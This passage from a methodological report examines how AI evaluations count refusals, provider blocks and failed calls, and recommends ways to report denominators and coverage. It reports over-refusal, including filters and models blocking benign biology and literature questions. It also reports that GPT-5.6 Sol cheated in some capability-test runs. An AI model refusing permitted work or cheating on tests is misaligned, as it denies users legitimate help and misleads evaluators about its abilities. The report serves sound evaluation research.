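In the side study, the researchers responded by not counting non-responsive outputs as refusals. They kept those outputs in the denominator, so each one counted as a non-refusal. The table shows the effect on DeepSeek R1 with no system prompt and with a system prompt instructing it to refuse when in doubt. The middle row is calculated from the published rates.

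| Treatment of non-responsive outputs | No system prompt | Told to refuse when in doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as refusals | 93.3% | 77.2% |
| Left out | 69% | 58% |
| Counted as non-refusals | 15.0% | 31.1% |

In the first two rows, telling R1 to be cautious appears to make it refuse less often. In the third row, which gives the published result, the instruction doubles its refusal rate. The third treatment is the most plausible because the researchers found real answers in outputs labelled non-responsive, but it assumes that none of those outputs was a refusal. Regrading the saved responses with a working judge would have been safer than changing the definition.

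### When most of a provider's refusals are blocks

The paper's best-known comparison is between Anthropic and other providers. After adjusting for task type and risk tier, Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals) were 21 times as high for Claude models as for other models. Clustering the responses by prompt gives a 95% interval of 14.6 to 30.3, while clustering by model gives 5.7 to 77.6. The wider interval is more appropriate because the comparison has only four Claude models and 14 others.

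Most of Claude's refusals were probably blocks. In the control test, all of them were. In the side study, 1,302 of the 3,600 calls never reached the judges, which is exactly the number of refusals implied by the published rates for the two Claude models. The main results don't break down blocks by model, but there is little reason to expect a different pattern.

This undermines one of the paper's arguments. In the main study, 99.8% of Claude's 2,223 refusals were recorded with the reason "safety policy". The researchers interpret this as a sign that Anthropic's system uses a small set of standard refusal templates, but they gave every block that reason automatically. If nearly all the refusals were blocks, the reasons are uniform because of how the researchers recorded them, and they aren't evidence of how Claude words its refusals.

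Weidener and colleagues say that the comparison concerns Anthropic's whole service, not the model alone. Read that way, it can help a biologist choose a provider. Even when the targets were human proteins, the Claude models refused 83.6% of enzyme-design requests, compared with 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure.

The comparison is very weak evidence about the models behind the filter, because the result depends on how blocks are counted. If all 2,218 Claude refusals labelled "safety policy" were blocks, the models wrote about 600 responses, of which five were refusals. Claude's refusal rate would then be 79% with the blocks counted as refusals and 0.8% with them left out, compared with an average of about 18% for the other 14 models.

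The models' own refusal rate on the full set of prompts could be anywhere from 0.2% to 79%, and neither figure measures it. Excluding blocked calls would also make the comparison uneven, because the prompts that got through were mostly benign. It would leave almost nothing to compare in the dual-use tier, where every Claude call counted as a refusal.

Three of the four Claude models also had suspiciously similar refusal rates. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each refused 75.0% of calls, and Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.6%. A single filter in front of all three would explain this. If so, the three models amount to little more than one observation, and even the wider interval for the odds ratio may be too narrow.

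A stricter filter in front of an unchanged model could also explain the increase at Opus 4.7. The researchers call the increase a calibration regression and relate it to the way training on human feedback can make models too cautious. That may be right, but the data fit both explanations.

It is unclear whose filter it was, because the paper attributes filtered responses in different places to Amazon's Bedrock service, to OpenRouter (a company that passes requests on to many models) and to Anthropic's own interface. Recording the route and original stop reason for each call would have made this clear.

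### Explicit nulls in a test of advice

The other studies mostly measure something other than refusal, which affects how reasonable their counting rules are. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) tested whether models offer sympathy in place of the practical help a user needs. They ran 230 scenarios once on each of 18 models, for 4,140 calls. Six calls failed, leaving 4,134 responses to score. The benchmark stores the failed calls as explicit nulls.

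The loss is tiny overall, but its importance depends on which model and scenarios the six failed calls affected. Ariel and Laban base their main measure on 130 scenarios per model. If all six failures had affected those scenarios for one model, its rate would be uncertain by 4.6 percentage points. Their second measure, of unwanted practical advice when the user only needs comfort, has just 35 scenarios per model, so six failures there would make the rate uncertain by 17 points. With explicit nulls, a reader can check which model and scenarios lost responses, which isn't possible from a total of 4,134 alone.

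The published formula for the main measure divides by all 130 scenarios. Taken literally, it would count a null as a response without the fault, so the denominator should shrink by one for each missing response. But six nulls couldn't change the main finding that models differ widely, because the models' rates on this measure range from 0.0% to 37.7%.

### Failures scored as zero

*JMed48k*, the benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, treats failed calls as wrong answers. That suits a licensing exam, but it can distort the study's test of whether models use the images in 2,579 of the questions. The researchers asked each of these questions with and without its images and compared the answers. A model that is right only with the images seems to need them, and one that is right only without them seems to have been misled by them.

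A failed call in either run would look like an effect of the images. Suppose a model can answer certain questions correctly with or without the images, and 2% of calls fail at random. The images would then appear to help on about 2% of those questions and hurt on another 2%. These errors cancel in the net effect if both runs fail equally often. But requests with images are larger and may fail more often, which would make the images look less useful than they are. Recording the failed call as null and excluding that pair would avoid the problem, provided the failure was unrelated to the answer.

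*JMed48k* leaves some gaps out of its scores instead of counting them as zeros. It excludes 93 questions for every model because the Japanese authorities withdrew them or published no usable answer. It also leaves DeepSeek-R1 out of the image results because that model can't process images.

Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) also scored missing answers as zero in *The LALA Benchmark*. This hardly mattered in one case but changed a ranking in another. They tested 17 models on 236 expert-written questions about language, logic and literature. In the first run, people graded one answer to each question. In the second, each model answered up to ten rewordings of 222 of the questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the main judge.

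In the first run, 41 of 4,012 answers were blank. Foster and colleagues recalculated the scores using only questions for which all 17 models had returned text, which left 187 of the 222 shared questions. No model's score moved by more than 1.3 percentage points, and the top eight models kept the same ranks.

In the second run, 860 of 36,227 responses (2.4%) failed. But 757 of the failures came from one model, Ministral 3 14B Reasoning, and made up 35.5% of its responses. The table compares it with Ministral 3 14B Instruct, a model of the same size from the same family.

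| Run and treatment of failures | Reasoning | Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reworded questions, failures scored as zero | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| Reworded questions, failures left out | 29.8% | 28.3% |
| Original questions, graded by people, no failures | 29.7% | 34.9% |

Leaving out the failures puts Reasoning ahead of Instruct. For Reasoning, every version of 23 questions failed, so the second row covers only the other 199. Dropping those 23 questions alone would raise its score from 19.3% to about 21.5%. The other eight points of the increase come from leaving out its remaining failures. Instruct's score barely changes on the 199 questions, so they were probably not much easier than the full set.

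Missing output accounts for the 8.6-point deficit in the first row, but Reasoning's lead of only 1.5 points doesn't show that it is the better model. When people graded the original run, in which neither model had any failures, Reasoning scored 5.2 points below Instruct. The runs also differed in their judges, question wording and Reasoning's temperature, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

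Whether zero is fair depends on why the responses failed. Reasoning's failed records contained token identifiers, the numbers that stand for pieces of text, but no readable answer. In a test of usable answers, a zero is reasonable if the model kept generating without ever answering, but not if the evaluation software failed to convert the numbers into text. Reasoning had no failures in the run at temperature 1 and 757 in the run at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). Greedy decoding can make a model repeat itself endlessly, which might explain the difference.

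Safety filters caused all 47 of Claude Fable 5's failures in the second run. These failures made up 2.2% of its responses and were scored as zero, so leaving them out would probably raise its score of 62.0% by one or two points. Its rank would not change, because it was in first place even with the zeros, six points ahead of the next model.

Some of the zeros are probably over-refusals. The filter blocked every version of three questions in a benchmark about language and literature. In the first run, Fable also returned nothing for six questions, but the logs don't show whether a filter was responsible. One of the six asked for an analysis of a sentence made up largely of invented words. Llama 3.1 8B refused in ordinary text to discuss the grammar of the phrase "in sexless marriages". The average score doesn't distinguish between blocks, refusals that leave the question unanswered, and badly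 wrong answers.

### A cap on images

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* leaves missing cases out of each model's average. The study tested ten models on diagnosing 300 hospital patients and allowed up to five attempts when a call failed for reasons other than a size limit. A cap of 100 images per request cut the Claude models' response rates to about 65%. Claude 4.1 Opus diagnosed 195 patients and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 197, while most of the other models diagnosed at least 287.

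Scoring the missing cases as zero would have reversed the comparison with the hospital's own doctors. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 3.17 on the cases it answered, and the diagnoses that doctors had recorded on the wards averaged 2.50. Zeros for the 103 missing cases would lower Claude's average to 2.08, so it would appear to do worse than the doctors because of a limit on file uploads.

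Leaving out the missing cases could have given Claude an unfair advantage if patients with many scans were harder to diagnose. The researchers therefore compared all ten models on the 195 patients that every model had diagnosed. The scores were very similar to those based on each model's available cases, and the same three models from OpenAI and Google stayed on top.

This check is convincing because the other models diagnosed most of the patients for whom Claude returned no diagnosis, so their scores would have shown whether those cases were harder. It can't show how Claude would have done on those cases with a higher cap. The response rate is also worth reporting next to the score, because a hospital would want to know that the service couldn't process a third of its patients' records.

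The researchers also shortened scans of more than 90 images to 90, partly to reduce the number of cases missing because they exceeded Claude's limit. Every model received the shortened scans, which kept the comparison even, but all of them had less detail to work with because of one provider's cap.

### Repeated refusals and uneven batches

PentestEval, a benchmark of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into computer systems), reran calls that ended in refusals. This can make sense in a test of skill. If a model refuses a task half the time, rerunning it gives the evaluator an answer to grade and keeps the planned number of answers per task. But the score then describes how well the model does when it agrees to help, so a user who gets one attempt would see worse results.

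A refusal rate calculated from the final records would be too low because, as explained earlier, retrying until a model complies hides its refusals. A benchmark that needs to rerun refusals can save the first attempts and calculate the refusal rate from those. It also needs a rule for tasks that the model refuses every time. Dropping them would limit the score to tasks the model will attempt, while giving them a zero would make the score reflect refusals as well as skill.

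A study of speech and age lost calls unevenly because rate limits hit one batch. After reweighting to correct for this, its result on one question was 41.3%, compared with an earlier figure of 45.3%. The reweighted result is the better estimate. However, the earlier set of responses also contained duplicates, which gave some responses extra weight, so the two percentages don't show how much of the difference came from each problem. Removing the duplicates and recalculating the result before reweighting the batches would separate the two effects.

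### Cheating runs and the time horizon

Capability tests face a similar choice when a model cheats. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR estimated this for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated in some of its runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon |
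| --- | --- |
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | About 71 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours |

A cheating run produces a result, so it isn't missing data in the usual sense, but it doesn't show whether the model could have completed the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure assumes that it couldn't, and counting it as a success assumes that it could, or that cheating is good enough. Discarding the run assumes that the model would have done about as well as it did on comparable tasks where it didn't cheat, which may be too generous if models tend to cheat when they are stuck.

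The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. A time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so if success falls slowly as tasks get longer, reclassifying a few runs can change the time horizon a lot. A refusal rate, however, can't change by more than the share of calls that are disputed.

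## Reporting counts, denominators and uncertainty

Readers need the counts behind a refusal rate to work out how many calls are in dispute. A rate of 19.6% could come from 196 refusals in 1,000 successful calls, or from 98 refusals in 500 successful calls when another 500 failed.

### What to report

The table lists what a reader needs to recompute a refusal rate, or to calculate a different one from the same run.

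| Item | Why a reader needs it |
| --- | --- |
| Number of prompts, their source and the dataset version | The number of prompts limits how precisely the rate describes similar prompts |
| Repeat count, *K* | An any-of-*K* rate means nothing without it, and repeats add less information than new prompts |
| Scheduled calls | The evaluator fixes this number before the run, so failures can't shrink it |
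| A count for every outcome | Readers can regroup the outcomes under their own definition of refusal |
| The denominator in words | The same counts produce several different percentages |
| Coverage by model and by prompt | Uneven losses can bias a comparison even when total coverage is high |
| Retry rules and the number of retried calls | Retries can replace long answers or blocks and leave no gap in the final data |
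| Settings, provider, safeguards and dates | Settings change refusal probabilities, and a provider can change its filter without changing the model |
| Grader and treatment of partial compliance | Both can move the rate by several points |
| Method for the interval | An interval for similar prompts differs from one for these prompts only |

The outcome counts should add up to the number of scheduled calls. If they don't, some calls are missing or the evaluator counted some twice.

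This works only if the software records each outcome separately. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, the guide for a public collection of evaluations built on Inspect, advises storing the reason each run ended and distinguishing "no data" from an empty value. In Python, the common shorthand `if not response` is true for both an empty string and a missing value, so a script that uses it treats an empty reply and a failed call the same way.

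The guide also warns that Inspect averages scores across repeats but not the metadata stored with them. A custom metric that reads scores from the metadata can therefore give wrong results when there is more than one response per prompt. It's safer to count outcomes from the individual records.

### From 1,000 calls to one published line

Suppose an evaluator sends each of 200 prompts five times. The table shows how the 1,000 calls ended and how each outcome counts in two possible refusal rates.

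| Outcome | Calls | Rate for the service | Rate among the model's scored responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal in words | 150 | Refusal | Refusal |
| Provider block | 30 | Refusal | Left out |
| Compliance | 740 | Not a refusal | Not a refusal |
| Transport failure | 60 | Left out | Left out |
| Unscored response | 20 | Left out | Left out |
| Total | 1,000 | 180/920 = 19.6% | 150/890 = 16.9% |

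For the service, 920 of 1,000 calls ended in a verdict, so coverage is 92%. The worst-case bounds on the refusal rate are 18.0%, if none of the other 80 calls would have counted as refusals, and 26.0%, if all of them would have.

Dividing the 150 refusals in words by all scheduled calls instead gives 15.0%, and counting everything except compliance as refusal gives 26.0%. A paper could call any of these percentages "the refusal rate", so it has to spell out the denominator. The evaluator should also choose the main rate before the run, because choosing afterwards makes it possible to pick the most convenient one.

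Readers can recompute the rate from the totals, but not its confidence interval. Treating the 920 verdicts as independent would give a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. But responses to the same prompt tend to agree, so suppose resampling whole prompts gives 2.4 points instead. The 95% interval then runs from 14.9% to 24.3%. Readers could check that interval only with the results for each prompt, so the evaluator should release those as well.

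The published line could read:

> The service refused 180 of the 920 calls that ended in a verdict (19.6%; 95% interval for similar prompts 14.9% to 24.3%, from resampling prompts). Provider blocks account for 30 of those refusals. We scheduled 1,000 calls (200 prompts, five each), of which 60 failed in transport and 20 returned responses that the grader could not score. The refusal rate over all scheduled calls is 18.0% if none of those 80 calls are counted as refusals and 26.0% if all of them are.

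The report can give coverage by prompt in one more sentence. For example, 140 prompts might have all five verdicts, 46 have four, 12 have three and two have none. These are the same 920 verdicts, but they cover only 198 prompts. Random failures rarely remove all five responses to a prompt, so the evaluator should find out why two prompts have no verdicts.

The 20 unscored responses are the easiest missing results to fill in, because the text already exists. If a person reads them and finds five refusals and 15 compliant answers, the rate becomes 185/940, or 19.7%. The rate hardly changes, but the worst-case range narrows to 18.5%–24.5%.

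### Failed requests in the cultural-norms study

This kind of disclosure takes little space. Eriksson and colleagues' study of cultural norms uses one short paragraph to report that 84 of GPT-5's 82,935 calls returned no content, and that these were 74 failed requests, nine responses that reached the output limit and one empty string.

They also disclose that they broke the retry rule in their preregistration, a plan filed before data collection. The rule allowed up to three new attempts before they excluded a failed call, but they did not retry any of the 84. Each affected combination of society and scenario still had four of its five repeats.

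That last detail shows that the losses weren't concentrated on particular questions. If 84 losses fell at random among about 16,600 combinations, the chance that no combination lost more than one response would be roughly 85%. The pattern is therefore consistent with random failures, although it can't rule out other causes.

For three later models, the researchers did retry failed calls, up to three times, and every call eventually returned a bare number. That result doesn't show how many first attempts failed, so an evaluator who retries should report that count too.

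The same study had a much larger gap in its ratings, which the researchers found only after they had preregistered the follow-up with the later models. A parsing fault had left the stored rating blank for most of GPT-5's calls. Only 15.6% of the 67,340 calls in the main collection had a rating in the data file, an average of fewer than one per combination instead of five. The researchers had saved every raw reply, so they could extract the missing ratings without calling the model again.

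The correction lowered the variation between societies in GPT-5's estimates from 58% to 49% of the variation in the survey, and raised the average correlation with the survey from 0.21 to 0.27. Averages of fewer ratings are noisier, which would have inflated the variation and weakened the correlation in the first analysis. Reporting the share of calls with a rating would have exposed the fault immediately, since more than four in five were missing one.

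### Rules from surveys and clinical trials

Survey researchers have long had to deal with people who decline an interview and people who never answer the phone. Under the *Standard Definitions* published by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), researchers give every sampled case one final code, such as complete interview, partial interview, refusal or non-contact, and calculate their rates from the totals. AAPOR defines six numbered response rates, four cooperation rates and three refusal rates, and researchers are expected to state which one they used.

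AAPOR's first refusal rate divides refusals by all cases that might be eligible, including people the interviewers never reached. Treating transport failures as non-contacts and keeping unscored responses in the denominator gives a refusal rate of 18.0% in the 1,000-call example. One of AAPOR's cooperation rates covers only people who took part or refused. In the example it would be 740/920, or 80.4%, and the remaining 19.6% is the refusal rate in the published line. Both calculations are legitimate, but a reader has to know which one the evaluator chose.

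AAPOR also allows researchers to estimate how many cases of unknown eligibility were eligible, if they explain the basis for the estimate. Evaluators who assume a refusal rate for lost calls should likewise explain their basis for it. An assumed range of 5% to 20%, for example, needs supporting evidence such as error logs or results from similar prompts.

Clinical trial reporting places more emphasis on where the losses occurred. Under the CONSORT guidelines, a trial report should include a flow diagram showing how many people were assigned to each treatment, how many received it, how many were lost or excluded and why, and how many were analysed. The report should also give the denominator of each analysis and the precision of each result.

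An evaluator can use the same layout with a column for each model, starting with scheduled calls and ending with the calls in the refusal rate. A reader could then see, for example, that one model lost 80 calls to a rate limit while another lost none. The diagram also needs a line for retries, because an evaluator can resend a prompt after a failed call, whereas a trial can't replace a lost patient with an identical one. The new response may differ from the one that was lost.

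### Official guidance on AI evaluations

Official guidance for AI evaluations is newer and mostly concerns capability tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. One of the draft's three main sections covers how to analyze and report results.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the NIST draft. NAAIMES is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. Its July guidance asks evaluators to:

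- document the number of trials per item and how they combine the trials into one score
- document the sampling settings, the provider and whether safeguards were on
- keep full logs of both the tested model and the grader, along with the model version and the version of the code
- label each log by purpose, for example as a debugging run or the final test
- report standard errors or intervals.

The labels help a reader tell whether a published result came from the planned final run or from one of several attempts.

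However, the guidance places refusal testing outside its scope. It treats refusals mainly as something that can hide a model's capabilities, and suggests that evaluators may need to adjust prompts to reduce them. That makes sense when measuring capabilities, but in a refusal evaluation it would change the behaviour being measured.

NAAIMES gives no rule for denominators or failed calls either. It recommends established software such as Inspect, partly because such software provides standard ways to handle errors. But, as the section on evaluation software showed, different Inspect settings can produce different refusal rates from the same run. An evaluator could follow the guidance and keep everything needed to recompute the rate, yet still publish a percentage without stating its denominator.

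NIST's plans for its AITE programme leave a similar gap. According to NIST (2026), the public results will include each model's dataset, task, metric, scores and measures of uncertainty. That list doesn't include failed calls, and a measure of uncertainty doesn't replace a count of them.

### Comparing models on the same items

When different items are missing for different models, their published rates describe different sets of prompts. *JudgeSense*, the test of models used as graders, therefore recomputes comparisons on the items that every grader answered. It also reports more than one figure for refusals. It sends each item under two wordings of the instructions and counts a call as refused only if the provider flags it, so its refusals are what this report calls provider blocks.

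The three figures are the share of all calls that ended in a refusal, the share of pairs with a refusal under exactly one wording, and the share of pairs with a refusal under both. The second and third figures can distinguish graders that have the same overall refusal rate. Suppose two graders each refuse a quarter of their calls. One always refuses the same items under both wordings, so 25% of its pairs have two refusals and none has just one. The other refuses at random, so about 6% of its pairs have two refusals and 38% have one.

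An evaluator who sends each prompt twice without changing the wording can report the same three figures. The share of pairs with exactly one refusal helps readers judge whether more repeats would have been useful.

The clearest example in *JudgeSense* is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had to choose the more relevant of two passages from a collection about COVID-19. Its 1,000 calls produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed responses. Counting refusals as format failures would give a failure rate of 41.7%, but among the 751 calls Sonnet did not refuse, the rate was 22.4%. The paper gives the refusal rate as 24.7%, although 249 out of 1,000 is 24.9%.

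For 187 of the 250 items, Sonnet and the two other Claude graders all gave answers under both wordings. Restricting the comparison to those items changed the estimated effect of wording by no more than 0.008 for any of the three. This suggests that the graders didn't differ because they had answered different sets of items.

However, the restriction discards a quarter of the items, which would make confidence intervals about 16% wider if the remaining items were otherwise similar. The discarded items are also the ones that at least one grader would not judge, so the result may not hold for the most sensitive material. Adding another grader could shrink the common set again and change already published comparisons.

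A common set also does not show what the missing verdicts would have been. For Sonnet, 130 of the 500 pairs were unresolved, so the agreement between the two wordings could be anywhere from 48.6% to 74.6%. *JudgeSense* reports that range because a change of wording can cause a refusal, and leaving out such refusals removes part of the effect under study.

A refusal evaluation has to adapt this method by counting refusals as valid responses. Keeping only the prompts that every model answered would remove every prompt that any model always refused, and with them much of what the evaluation is meant to measure. In a comparison of services, provider blocks are valid too. The common set should contain the prompts for which every model has at least one valid response. The evaluator can then compare the models' rates on this set, averaged by prompt.

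Even then, the common set can shrink quickly as the number of models grows. If ten models each lose an independent random 5% of the prompts, only about 60% of the prompts remain. Comparing two models at a time keeps about 90% for each pair, but each pair has its own set of prompts, so the results may not form a consistent ranking.

### Fitting the counts into a headline table

A fair objection to full accounting is that it would make the main results table hard to read. With ten items for each of 19 models, the table would have 190 entries, and most readers only want to know which models refuse more. Several refusal rates side by side could also leave readers unsure which one to use.

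The headline table can show only one main rate with its interval, the fraction it comes from and the coverage. For the example above, that is "19.6% (14.9–24.3), 180/920, 92%". A note below the table can define the denominator, and the full outcome counts can go in an appendix or a data file.

How prominently to report missing calls depends on how much they could change the results. When six of 13,395 calls time out, as in *RefusalBench*, one sentence is enough. If two models' refusal rates differ by three percentage points and one model lost 8% of its calls, the missing calls could reverse the ranking, so the worst-case range should appear next to the rates. The evaluator should apply the same rule to every model, including those whose ranges look bad.

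Publishing the individual records is harder when the prompts or answers contain dangerous material. The evaluator can remove the text and still release a prompt identifier, the repeat number, the outcome, the stop reason and the number of attempts for each call. Readers could then recompute the rates, coverage and intervals, but they couldn't check the grader's verdicts against the responses.
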